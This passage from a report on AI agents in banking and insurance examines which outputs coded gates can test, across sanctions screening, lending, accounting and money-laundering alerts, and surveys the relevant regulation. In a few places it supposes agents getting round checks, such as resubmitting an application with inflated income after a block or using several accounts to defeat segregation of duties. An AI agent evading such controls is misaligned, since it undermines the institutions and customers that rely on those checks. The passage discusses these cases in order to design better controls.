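| Yuri | Iouri | 3 | 0.78 | 0 | 78 | Block |
| Maria | Mario | 4 | 0.87 | 4 | 92 | Pass |

With a threshold of 85, the gate stops Mario and lets Iouri through. Lowering the threshold to 75 catches Iouri but still stops Mario. No threshold gets both right, because the wrong match scores higher than the correct one. OFAC's tool also uses Soundex, which groups names by sound but always keeps the first letter. It therefore gives Yuri and Iouri different codes, while Maria and Mario get the same one.

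Real screening systems use full names and additional formulas, but they still miss people. Bank of Scotland paid a £160,000 penalty after a customer on the UK's Russia sanctions list opened an account using a passport with a common variant of their name. The law firm BCLP reports in *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* that the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39 between 8 and 24 February 2023. *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), from the UK's sanctions office, OFSI, advises firms to ask whether their software can handle such variants and, where the risk justifies it, to consider commercial lists as well as the official one.

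Apple's screening tool failed to match an app developer recorded as "SIS DOO" with the sanctioned company "SIS d.o.o.", according to OFAC. A language model would probably have recognised them as the same name. A bank could therefore let a model add alerts that the fixed formula misses, but not cancel any that the formula produces.

The bank must also choose the threshold. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend one and tells users of its tool to rely on their own risk assessments. Replacing the formula in a software update in effect creates a new gate, because it can change which names match even if the threshold stays the same. OFAC added another formula in January 2021 and, in *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021), advised anyone who had tested the old version to test again.

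For domestic transfers through the US automated clearing house, which processes payments in batches, FFIEC makes each bank responsible for checking its own customer, whether sender or recipient, and each relies on the other's screening. When a payment passes its own bank's gate, an agent should not conclude that the bank has cleared both parties.

### Lending

Many lenders use automated underwriting software, which applies the lender's policy to each loan application and approves it, declines it or refers it to a person. The policy may set a minimum credit score, a maximum loan relative to the value of a house, and a maximum share of income that can go to debt payments. These limits are output gates if the software checks them before the lender makes an offer and the agent cannot change them.

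Suppose a bank caps debt payments at 43% of monthly income. US regulators used the same limit for a protected category of mortgages until they replaced it with a test based on the loan's price. A borrower earns $6,000 a month and would owe $2,700 a month on all debts, including the new loan. An AI agent reads the borrower's documents and fills in the application.

| | Correct income | Misread income |
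|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt payments | $2,700 | $2,700 |
| Monthly income entered | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Ratio | 45% | 38.6% |
| Result at a 43% cap | Block | Pass |

The agent might have counted a one-off $1,000 bonus as regular pay. The gate worked correctly in both cases, but it approved a loan that the bank's policy prohibits because 38.6% is below 43%. The loan passes at any income above $2,700 ÷ 0.43, or about $6,279, so overstating the borrower's income by 5% would have been enough. The loan would also pass with the correct income if the agent missed a $150 monthly car payment, which would lower the ratio to 42.5%.

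A gate relies on the fields that an agent fills in, so any errors there carry over into its checks. This is a bigger problem for loans than for share orders. If an agent enters 50,000 shares instead of 5,000, the order is for 50,000 shares, and the broker's gate can test the size of the trade that would take place. If an agent overstates a borrower's income as $7,000, the lender's gate tests that figure rather than the borrower's actual income.

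The bank could take the income directly from payroll or tax records that the agent cannot edit. If it needs the agent to read documents, it could compare the agent's figure with an independent record and escalate any large difference. Even a 5% tolerance would allow an income of $6,290 for this borrower, which is enough for the loan to pass. A safer rule would calculate the ratio with the lower of the two figures, although it would wrongly block some loans when the independent record is out of date.

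Repeated attempts are another risk. If the software reports that the ratio is too high, an agent trying to complete the application may search the documents for more income and resubmit. Some corrections will be legitimate, such as adding income from a second job the agent had missed. The bank could accept a higher income only with a new supporting document and escalate the application after a second failure. Like the message limits in trading, these rules would check the sequence of attempts as well as each one.

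For most home loans, US law requires the lender to determine, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay, and to verify income with reliable third-party records. It does not require software to calculate a ratio and block the loan. Other rules require lenders to explain refusals, but this does not prevent bad approvals.

Supervisory guidance covers the scoring model more directly than the agent that supplies its data. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models as part of an update to its principles for model risk management, the process by which a bank tests, approves and monitors the quantitative models it relies on. According to Crowell & Moring, the new principles expressly exclude generative and agentic AI. They could therefore cover a bank's credit model but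 not the agent that misread the payslip.

Lenders and insurers may also replace some of their existing rules. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation by the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes banks using decision trees and neural networks to score borrowers. Insurers have historically relied on rule-based systems, which AI is gradually replacing or supplementing. If a firm replaces a coded limit with a language model's assessment, it removes a gate, even if the new system decides better on average.

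### Accounting

Accounting software records every transaction as at least one debit and one credit. Almost any modern ledger blocks an entry unless its total debits equal its total credits. This stops an agent from posting an entry with $12,000 on one side and $1,200 on the other.

Checking that debits equal credits does not test whether the agent chose the right accounts. Suppose a bank pays $12,000 for office cleaning and the agent records the payment as a purchase of equipment. The entry balances, because cash falls by $12,000 and equipment rises by $12,000. But cleaning is an expense and should have reduced profit, while the bank writes off equipment over several years, so the accounts overstate profit by $12,000 until the write-off begins. A person comparing the ledger with the bank statement could also miss the mistake, because both show the same $12,000 payment.

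A firm can use posting rights to limit which accounts an agent can write to. An agent that handles office bills, for example, might have no access to the equipment account. The accounting software can also check each entry. It can reject entries dated in a month the firm has already closed, or require an asset number for any equipment purchase. The asset number rule would stop a cleaning bill wrongly entered as equipment, unless the agent supplied a valid asset number. If the agent could also create asset numbers, it could satisfy the rule without correcting the entry.

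Segregation of duties divides incompatible tasks among several people, so that no one person can add a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it. Accounting systems can enforce this by rejecting certain combinations of roles for one user account. Firms have an incentive to give an agent such a combination, because they save the most time when it handles an invoice from beginning to end. If a firm gives the agent a separate account for each task, the software may find no conflict, even though one agent controls the whole process. To detect the conflict, the software would need a record of which accounts belong to the same agent.

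US-listed companies must maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that management has authorised transactions and that the company can prepare proper financial statements. The law does not specify a balancing check or a list of incompatible roles, so firms choose those controls themselves, and their auditors may test them. A bank that wants to give an agent access to its ledger already has many of the necessary gates, but its role checks were designed for people who each have one account and one job.

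### Agents that release what a gate has stopped

So far, the agent has prepared an output and a gate has tested it. Banks can also have an agent review what the gate has stopped. For example, a fraud rule might hold any payment above $5,000 to a new recipient. The agent reads the customer's history, perhaps messages the customer, and releases the payment if it looks genuine. The rule still holds every such payment, but the agent now decides whether the money leaves.

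Using an agent to review blocked payments is attractive because gates produce many false blocks. In sanctions screening, for example, most people whose names resemble a listed one have done nothing wrong. But the large number of false blocks also makes the agent's accuracy easy to misread. Suppose a bank's software produces 1,000 sanctions alerts, of which two are correct. An agent that dismisses every alert is right 99.8% of the time, yet it releases both payments that the bank had to freeze. The bank needs to count how many of the correct matches the agent catches, and because there are so few, it may also have to test the agent on invented cases.

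Existing sanctions rules address who makes these decisions. US examiners sample dismissed alerts, and the FFIEC tells them that someone outside the business line should resolve false matches, so that an employee who wants to keep a customer does not decide whether that customer is on the list. An agent that reports to the compliance department might still defeat the purpose of this separation if the business line writes its instructions or measures it by how quickly payments go through. New York's rule requires qualified personnel or outside consultants to be responsible for reviewing and deciding on alerts. That wording would allow an agent to help them, but a bank would struggle to show that they were responsible if they never looked at the agent's decisions.

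In November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, an AI framework for its examiners. According to Crowell & Moring, its examples of the most critical uses include releasing fraud holds, making payments autonomously and gaining access to markets. The framework puts decisions on money-laundering alerts one tier lower. A sanctions alert on a pending payment seems closer to a fraud hold, since dismissing it may release money that the bank cannot recover.

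The framework creates no new requirements, so this classification does not oblige a bank to put a gate on the agent's decision, but it rightly focuses on what the agent can do. As Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An agent with a "release" button needs stronger controls than one that writes a recommendation for an investigator, even if both use the same model.

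A bank could put a second gate on the release. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the framework suggests that banks may define an agent's boundaries in testable terms. The gate could let the agent dismiss a sanctions alert only if the name score is below 95 and the customer's verified date of birth differs from the one on the list. Every other alert would go to a person. In the earlier example, Mario scores 92 and has a different date of birth from the listed Maria, so the agent could release his payment. The date must come from a record that the agent cannot edit, or the second gate will have the same weakness as the debt-to-income check.

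If the name score and date of birth are enough to justify a release, the bank could write that rule into its screening software and would not need an agent. The agent is most useful for the remaining alerts, where someone has to weigh a partial address against an old newspaper report. For those, a gate can confirm only that the agent consulted both sources.

### The four areas compared

| Area | Coded check | Legal status | What remains untested |
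|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Format, balance, amount limits, two different user accounts | Mostly network rules, contracts and bank policy; EU law requires a name check on euro transfers but lets the customer proceed | Whether the customer owes the money and wants to pay it |
| Sanctions | Similarity between names, with a fixed threshold | US law requires the bank to freeze or reject; New York also requires a filter, which can be manual | Whether a similar name belongs to the listed person |
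| Lending | Credit score, debt-to-income ratio and other policy limits | US mortgage law requires a reasonable determination of ability to repay and verified income, but no coded block | Whether the fields describe the borrower correctly, unless the bank checks them independently |
| Accounting | Equal debits and credits, open dates, incompatible roles | US-listed companies need controls that give reasonable assurance, but can choose the checks | Whether the entry describes what happened |

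## Agents on work whose output is a judgement

The coded checks in payments, sanctions screening, lending and accounting compare an output with a number or a record. This comparison doesn't work for much of what banks and insurers pay people to write, such as a memo recommending a loan, a reason for closing a money-laundering alert or a proposal for a client. Language models can produce these quickly and fluently. The lack of a gate matters more if many firms give such work to agents and if no one checks the result before it takes effect.

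### How many firms use agents

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of the 352 financial firms surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 reported "active adoption" of agentic AI.

The 52% of firms in active adoption includes 29% that were still piloting agents and 23% that had reached one of two later stages, "scaling" or "transforming". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own summary, describes the whole 52% as "already experimenting with agentic AI", which better fits the firms running pilots. About 80 firms had reached the later stages. Of these, 32 were banks, insurers and other traditional institutions, and the rest were fintechs, younger firms that offer financial services mainly through software. Fintechs were well ahead of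 traditional institutions in pilots (33% against 24%) but barely ahead in deployment (25% against 23%).

The sample probably overstates adoption in one way and understates it in another. Participation was voluntary, the centre recruited firms through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and respondents rated their own progress. The centre warns that firms with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to answer. But about 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. Among firms with at least 50 staff, 57% were piloting or using agents, against 47% of smaller ones, so a sample with more large banks might have shown a higher figure. The centre also cites a 2026 survey by Nvidia in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. This is close to the centre's own 23%, although Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on and has an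 interest in showing high demand.

The survey's breakdown by function covers all kinds of AI, not just agents. The table shows the functions closest to judgement work, with trading for comparison.

| Function | Piloting or developing AI | AI fully deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 28% | 29% |
| Customer support | 46% | 27% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 28% | 26% |
| Money-laundering and identity checks | 28% | 24% |
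| Investment research | 34% | 18% |
| Regulatory compliance | 27% | 14% |
| Trading and portfolio analysis | 24% | 8% |
| Professional financial advice | 21% | 7% |
| Insurance claims | 18% | 7% |

Three times as many firms had fully deployed AI in money-laundering and identity checks as in trading, partly because many firms in the sample don't trade securities. Still, trading, which has the strictest mandatory gates, is far from the most common use of AI.

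These figures do not show where agents work, because fraud scoring, credit underwriting and the detection of unusual transactions are long-established uses of classical machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past cases and produces a score. A model that scores a transaction and leaves the rest to an investigator is not an agent. The categories are also loose. Eighty-two firms reported AI in claims management, but no sector in the sample, including insurance, had more than 74 firms, so some respondents must have had only a sideline in insurance or meant something else by "claims".

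The adoption figures also don't measure autonomy. A bank whose agent drafts emails for an employee to send counts as an adopter, and so does an insurer whose agent pays claims without human approval. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only 2% of the AI uses reported by UK financial firms involved fully autonomous decisions. Most firms had not yet tried agents at the time, so the share may well have risen.

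The two percentages measure different things, so both could be true. Suppose every firm uses AI for 50 tasks, and at half of the firms an agent does one of those tasks alone. The adoption rate is then 50% of firms, but only 1% of AI uses are fully autonomous. The Cambridge figure therefore shows that many firms use agents, not that half the industry lets them act without approval.

### Who acts on the output

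The FSB's June 2026 consultation on AI in finance includes case studies from real but unnamed institutions and shorter descriptions of common practice. Only the first system in the table is clearly an agent. The others mostly use generative AI to draft text or support a decision, which an agent could also do as one step in a longer task.

| Work | Institution | Output | What happens next | Control described |
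|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevention | Large international bank | A proposed rule for detecting fraud | The bank adds the rule to its fraud software | Analysts approve every rule first |
| Small-business lending | Medium-sized regional bank | Figures from financial documents and a draft credit narrative | Credit approvers use it as reference material | Approvers make the decision |
| Insurance quotes | Large international insurer | A preliminary assessment of a customer | It helps a salesperson choose an insurer | Underwriters review the draft |
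| Corporate banking | Global bank | Research and a client proposal | A relationship manager takes it to the client | None beyond the manager's own involvement |
| Money-laundering investigations | Medium-sized and large institutions | A narrative that combines several sources | It goes into the investigation report | None |
| Marketing compliance | Large asset managers | Comments on marketing and disclosure documents | It supports the compliance review | None |
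| Identity fraud | Digital bank | An alert about a customer's photograph | It feeds the bank's fraud investigations | None |

An institution with an entry of "none" may still have a control. The FSB chose its examples to illustrate good practice, and some are only a sentence or two long. A bank's case-management software might well refuse to file a report with an empty field, but that check would probably be left out of a case study about AI.

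#### A judgement that becomes a rule

The fraud agent is unusual because it helps to write output gates. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and from customers' activity on its digital channels. The agent looks for new fraud patterns in this data, assesses how serious they are and proposes a rule to catch them. It might suggest holding any payment over $2,000 to a new recipient if the customer registered a new phone that day. Deciding that this pattern indicates fraud is a judgement, but code can apply the proposed rule in the same way to every payment.

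The analysts can examine a rule carefully, but they could not examine every payment it will test. If the agent instead decided whether to hold each payment, the bank would need to trust millions of judgements. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% between the first halves of its 2025 and 2026 financial years. The comparison can't separate the agent's effect from changes in the amount of attempted fraud or in the bank's other defences.

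A bad rule could also do more harm than a bad decision about one payment. If the analysts approve a rule that wrongly flags holiday spending as fraud, the bank will block holidaymakers' cards until somebody notices. Approval protects customers only if the analysts can spot such errors beforehand, for instance by running the proposed rule on last summer's payments and counting the genuine ones it would have stopped.

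#### Drafts for an employee

Most of the other systems write something that an employee then uses. At the insurer, sales staff send about 4,000 email enquiries a month asking how an underwriter would view a particular customer. Preparing an answer used to take a business day for a simple case and two or three days for a complex one. The AI system now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it.

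A mistake in one of these assessments can still be caught when the customer makes a formal application, but it can also prevent that application. If the draft wrongly suggests that an insurer will charge a diabetic customer double, the salesperson may send the customer elsewhere, and the error will not be exposed. A gate could check that the customer's age in the assessment matches the email, but not whether the underwriting opinion was reasonable.

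The global bank's system prepares relationship managers for meetings with corporate clients. It draws on news, research reports and the bank's internal documents, and cut preparation time by about half in a pilot. The bank planned to extend it to about 3,500 managers in its 2026 financial year. Each manager can now hold around three times as many client conversations, including with companies that previously got little attention. Managers know these companies least, so they may find it harder to spot an error in a proposal. Software can easily catch a wrong interest rate if the bank keeps an approved price list, but catching a recommendation to borrow in dollars when the client earns mostly euros takes more knowledge of the client.

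The output of a compliance review system is itself a check on somebody else's work. An asset manager's tool might read a brochure and flag a claim that a fund is "safe". A compliance officer can dismiss unnecessary comments, but if the tool misses a misleading chart, the officer sees no comment and may assume that the page is fine. Code could reliably search every brochure for banned words and the required risk warning, but it would not find a chart that starts in the one year that makes the fund look good.

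Traders at some large banks and brokers use agents for research, such as comparing ways to hedge a position. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. An agent's mistaken research could lead to a bad trade, but any order a broker-dealer sends to a US exchange must still pass the mandatory checks. There is no equivalent final check on a loan memo or a client proposal.

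#### Outputs that reach the customer directly

In customer service, the customer may be the first person to read the output. According to the FSB, AI chatbots can handle routine enquiries, payments and loan requests. In one example it gives, the chatbot works alone until software detects that the customer is frustrated, or until there are more requests than it can manage, and then a person takes over.

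Customer frustration can be a sign that a chatbot is failing, but it misses wrong answers that please the customer. Someone wrongly told that the bank will waive a $400 fee for repaying a loan early is unlikely to sound frustrated. They may repay the loan that afternoon and discover the mistake on the next statement. If the chatbot had to enter the fee in a separate field before replying, the bank could check it against the loan record. Advice on whether to repay early would be harder to check.

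Automated investment advice has a similar problem. Several institutions use AI to build a profile of each customer, plan their investments and rebalance their holdings. The broker's gate tests the resulting orders, but not whether a 70-year-old customer should hold so many shares. A firm can code a limit for this, such as no more than 40% in shares for a customer with a low-risk profile. But if an AI system writes the profile from a conversation, an error in the profile will carry through to the limit, much as a misread payslip carried through to the debt-to-income check.

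Insurers are using more AI in claims handling, though adoption varies by country. As an example of suitable oversight, the FSB suggests that a person might approve every AI decision on health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. The example isn't evidence that insurers do this. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final guidance, issued in October, asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

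#### Opening an account

Identity checks at account opening involve less judgement than they might seem to. The digital bank in the FSB's case study compares a person's photograph with the faces of its existing customers. It also examines the background, because supposedly unrelated customers photographed in the same room might belong to a network of mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. The system converts each face into a set of numbers and measures how similar it is to other sets. If the bank applies a fixed threshold, face matching could serve as a gate in the same way as name matching in sanctions screening, with the same trade-off between false blocks and missed matches.

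An agent that investigates a similarity alert would have to judge whether the people flagged are a family or a fraud ring. It can't tell from a similarity score of 91, because two brothers who share a flat will also have similar faces and the same kitchen in the background of their photos.

### A money-laundering alert closed for the wrong reason

An invented case shows what a gate can and cannot do with this kind of output. A company that sells second-hand phones normally receives about $60,000 a month. Over two weeks, it receives $240,000 from three foreign buyers and sends $228,000 of it abroad within two days. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert because money passing quickly through an account is a common sign of laundering.

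An AI agent investigating the alert reads the customer's file, which describes a phone wholesaler with foreign clients. It finds three invoices the company supplied, for 150, 130 and 120 phones at $600 each. It searches sanctions lists for the buyers and finds no matches. It then closes the alert, explaining that the payments match invoices for 400 phones and are consistent with the customer's business.

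Before the closure takes effect, the bank's case-management software runs six checks.

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | All complete | Pass |
| Payment amounts | $90,000, $78,000 and $72,000, as in the bank's records | Pass |
| Quotations from the invoices | Identical to the documents | Pass |
| Arithmetic | 400 × $600 = $240,000 | Pass |
| Sanctions search | Completed for all three buyers | Pass |
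| Reason for closure | On the bank's approved list | Pass |

The explanation is complete, correctly formatted and accurately quoted, but its conclusion is wrong. The model of phone on the invoices sells second-hand for about $150, so 400 phones are worth about $60,000, and nothing explains the other $180,000. Inflating the price on an invoice is a well-known way to disguise a transfer of criminal money as trade. An experienced investigator who noticed the price would have escalated the case.

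This case meets four of the five requirements for a gate but lacks a rule that code can test. The output is structured, because the agent puts the amounts, documents and reason for closure in separate fields. The software intercepts the closure before it takes effect, and the agent cannot edit the checks. The reference data are good enough for the checks that the bank has written, but only the payment records belong to the bank. The invoices come from the customer, so comparing the agent's quotation from an invoice with the original shows only that the agent copied it correctly.

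The bank could buy a list of second-hand phone prices and add a rule that blocks the closure of an alert if an invoice price is more than double the listed one. The rule would block the closure here because the invoice price is four times the market price. But the company could then invoice for a model that really does sell for $600 and ship nothing. To catch that, the bank would need shipping records. It would also need a different price list for a customer that sells furniture. The rule might also wrongly block closure for an honest wholesaler that charges more than double for refurbished phones with a long warranty.

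Such rules are worth writing for common patterns, and a bank that investigates many phone wholesalers might find a price check very useful. But each rule tests only one way an explanation can fail. The investigator has to decide whether the explanation accounts for the money, and there is no fixed list of the ways it might not.

A much simpler gate would send every alert involving more than $100,000 to a person. That rule is easy to test and would have stopped this closure. But it doesn't examine the explanation, so it would also stop correct closures above that amount, and a launderer moving $90,000 at a time would get past it.

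Running the agent a second time might expose the problem, but only by luck. The agent might look up the price of the phones on one run and not on the next, just as one run in Khatchadourian's tests missed earlier cases because it used a different search term. It would then escalate the alert on the first run and close it on the second. Both explanations would pass the format and quotation checks, because both would accurately reflect what the agent had found.

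The agent's two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If it wrongly escalates an honest wholesaler, an investigator spends some time reading the file and probably closes it. If it wrongly closes a real case, the investigation ends, and the file contains a persuasive reason not to reopen it.

### How often agents get it wrong

The regional bank's lending system extracted financial data from documents with "over 80% accuracy". That would be a poor result if it applied to each figure and nobody checked them. If each figure had an 80% chance of being right and errors were independent, a loan file with ten figures would be entirely correct only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Even at 95% accuracy per figure, four files in ten would contain at least one error. But errors tend to cluster, since one bad scan can affect a whole page, so more files would be error-free than these calculations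 suggest.

These are errors in copying facts, and software can catch many of them. It can test whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, or compare revenue with the company's tax return. The system's narrative about the borrower is harder to assess. The bank asked its credit approvers, who rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. This rating measures usefulness rather than accuracy, so an approver might value a paragraph for raising a good question even if it gets the answer wrong, or value a fluent paragraph without noticing a mistake in it.

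In every case the bank tested, the system also matched manual review at finding inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud. This is more encouraging, but the test only compares the system with what people already find. If the bank's staff regularly miss inflated invoices, a system that also misses them will still match their performance. Preparing a preliminary credit proposal took 15 minutes instead of more than a day, so the bank could use some of the time saved to check the figures and still finish sooner.

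A system with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. Another bank in the FSB's case studies uses machine learning, rather than an agent, to warn of trouble at small businesses. In 2022 the system gave at least three months' warning of repayment problems on more than 95% of the loans that went bad. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 borrowers get into difficulty. A system that flags 19 of them has a 95% detection rate whether it also flags 10 healthy businesses or 400. The bank also reports that over 80% of the borrowers it identified avoided default. It attributes this to early help, such as new repayment schedules, but some of those businesses may never have been in danger.

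Experiments give clearer error rates, but their tasks leave less room for judgement. In the Santander experiment, an older model working from a written policy alone got only 42% of complete cases right, although a short program could have decided all of them correctly. The 94–95% agreement that Khatchadourian found in newer models measures consistency, so an agent that closed the phone wholesaler's alert on every run would score 100% even if closing it was wrong. Errors are easiest to measure on cases with a definite answer, which are also the cases where a bank least needs an agent.

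For real judgements, the definite answer may come late or never. Cardholders usually report a fraudulent payment when they see it on a statement, so a bank soon learns which payments its fraud system should have stopped. A bad loan can take years to default, and the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank may also never discover that it wrongly closed a money-laundering alert, because the customer has no reason to complain and the bank has lost no money. It will not learn its agent's error rate on closed alerts unless somebody reinvestigates a sample of them.

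This also makes success stories weak evidence. In the FSB's case studies, institutions describe their own achievements, and a bank is unlikely to volunteer an example in which its agent closed the wrong alerts, even if it knows of one. One case study does describe a setback, but it happened in testing. A large bank postponed using a machine-learning model in its trading business after finding that the model did not consistently beat the existing one and that its training data were unrepresentative. The bank could test the model because a trading model's predictions can be compared with what the market did, whereas testers of a credit memo or an alert closure often have only another person's opinion to compare it with.

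Firms seem well aware of the problem. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 70% of firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs among the main risks of AI, and 55% named the loss of human oversight. These answers measure concern rather than the number of errors, but they do not suggest that the industry trusts AI to make important judgements unaided.

### Do most functions lack a gate?

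The claim that most financial functions outside trading lack output gates would need a count to support it. The Cambridge survey counts the firms that use AI in each of 28 functions, but not the functions or firms that have gates. The FSB's examples show several kinds of work where the main control described is a person, or where none is described, but they cannot show how common either situation is.

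The answer would also depend on what one counted. Some of the most widespread uses of AI are in back-office work, where 79% of firms were piloting or using it for process automation and 75% for software development. Many software teams already have output gates in the form of automated tests that block faulty code before release, though these catch only the faults that someone has written a test for. Because programmers produce so many outputs, a count of all AI outputs might find gates on a large share of them, while a count that gave each function equal weight, including claims, advice, lending and investigations, might find far fewer. Neither count would show whether the gates tested the part of the output that mattered.

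The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that, where the output is a judgement, a gate can test the facts and figures around the conclusion but usually not the conclusion itself. The phone wholesaler's case supports this by argument rather than statistics, and the argument applies however many checks a bank already has. A bank could therefore truthfully report a gate on every closed alert and still have no coded check on whether the agent was right to close them.

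Some of the data for a proper count may already exist. According to the FSB, some large international banks keep a central inventory of their AI systems, and banks with agents have begun to record each agent's tools and guardrails. Other banks with fewer AI systems use a spreadsheet. A supervisor could make these inventories comparable by asking each bank to add what its coded checks test in each agent's output and whether the agent or its user can override them.

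## What regulators require of agents outside trading

A US broker must run automated checks on every order before it reaches the market. No comparable rule covers closing a money-laundering alert or refusing an insurance claim, but a good deal of regulation still applies to an agent that does this work. Separating binding rules on outcomes, binding rules on process, and guidance helps show how much of that regulation calls for a gate.

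A binding rule on outcomes sets a result and leaves the firm to decide how to achieve it. The UK's Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If an insurer's AI agent refuses valid claims, the insurer may breach the duty whether or not a person signed the refusal letters. The insurer therefore has good reason to check the letters before they go out, but it can choose how to check them.

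Nearly everything financial regulators have written specifically about agents is guidance. Guidance describes what a regulator regards as good practice, and a firm can usually depart from it without breaking the law. Most of the binding rules predate agents. A binding rule on process requires a particular step, such as giving reasons for a refusal or having a supervisor approve an advertisement.

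### Reasons for refusing a loan

When a US lender refuses an application for credit, Regulation B requires it to notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give its main reasons or, for a consumer, explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of a minimum score. They must also describe the factors the lender actually used.

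If an applicant's debt payments come to 45% of income, above the bank's 43% cap, and the underwriting software refuses the loan on that ground, it can record the reason, and a gate can block any letter that gives a different one. If an agent instead reads the whole file and makes the decision itself, its explanation is more text from the same language model and may not reflect what caused the decision. The agent might refuse the loan because of a gap in the applicant's employment and write that the debts were too high. A gate could confirm that the debts were high, but not that they caused the refusal.

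Regulation B does not require this gate or require a person to read the letter. It does give lenders a reason to keep their coded limits, because these make accurate explanations easy to produce.

### Messages to investors

FINRA's rules for US broker-dealers come closer to a mandatory check on written work. A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A retail communication is any written or electronic message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence. The firm must supervise correspondence, but it can decide how much to review based on risk, and it can usually review messages after sending them.

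Agents make this boundary harder to apply. Suppose a firm wants to tell 1,000 customers about a new bond fund. If its agent writes one email for all of them, a principal must approve it. If the agent instead writes each customer a different email about how the fund would fit their holdings, the firm might argue that it has sent 1,000 pieces of correspondence, none of which needed approval in advance. That argument would be weak if only the customer's name differed, but it becomes stronger as the agent personalises the emails more, which also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

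The rule requires human approval. A firm can enforce this with a gate that blocks emails to more than 25 customers without a principal's signature, but the rule doesn't require such a gate. FINRA also requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. Unlike the market access rule, these supervision requirements consist mainly of written procedures, designated supervisors and inspections rather than automated controls.

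### Automated decisions about people in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

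This right applies after the decision. A bank that qualifies for an exception can let an agent refuse a loan on its own, as long as a person will reconsider the refusal if the applicant asks. If the applicant doesn't ask, a person might never review the case.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each of the agent's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if employees almost always follow it.

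Article 22 can apply to a gate as well as to an agent. Software that declines any applicant whose debt payments exceed 43% of income also makes an automated decision. A bank that adds a hard block to guard against its agent's mistakes may therefore have to give rejected applicants a way to reach a person who can reconsider the result.

The UK inherited Article 22 but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the strict limits mainly cover decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, firms must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

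### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but it covers only some of the work financial agents do. It classifies a system as high-risk if a firm uses it to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Loans to companies, home insurance and money-laundering investigations also fall outside these two categories.

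Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. A bank or insurer that uses such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights. These people must be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system, but they do not have to approve each output before it takes effect.

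When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for an insurer's system that quotes a diabetic customer a high price for life insurance.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July, postponed them. They will now apply to credit scoring and to life and health insurance from 2 December 2027.

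A simple gate probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, because the Act's definition doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by people. The 43% cap would be ordinary software, even if the agent that fills in the income is part of a high-risk system. A lender could use the cap to help meet its duty to manage risks, but it could also choose other controls.

### US guidance that leaves out both the agent and the gate

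On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk management, most of which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as tailored to each bank's size, complexity and risks, and most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes deterministic, rule-based software from this definition unless its design or use relies on such theories. The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because both are new and changing quickly.

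The guidance can therefore apply to one step in a process but not the steps before and after it. The table applies the definition to a hypothetical lender.

| Step | Covered by the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads payslips and enters the income | No | The agencies excluded agentic AI |
| A statistical model calculates a credit score | Yes | It turns data into a numerical estimate |
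| Software blocks loans if debt payments exceed 43% of income | Probably not | It applies a fixed rule to simple arithmetic |
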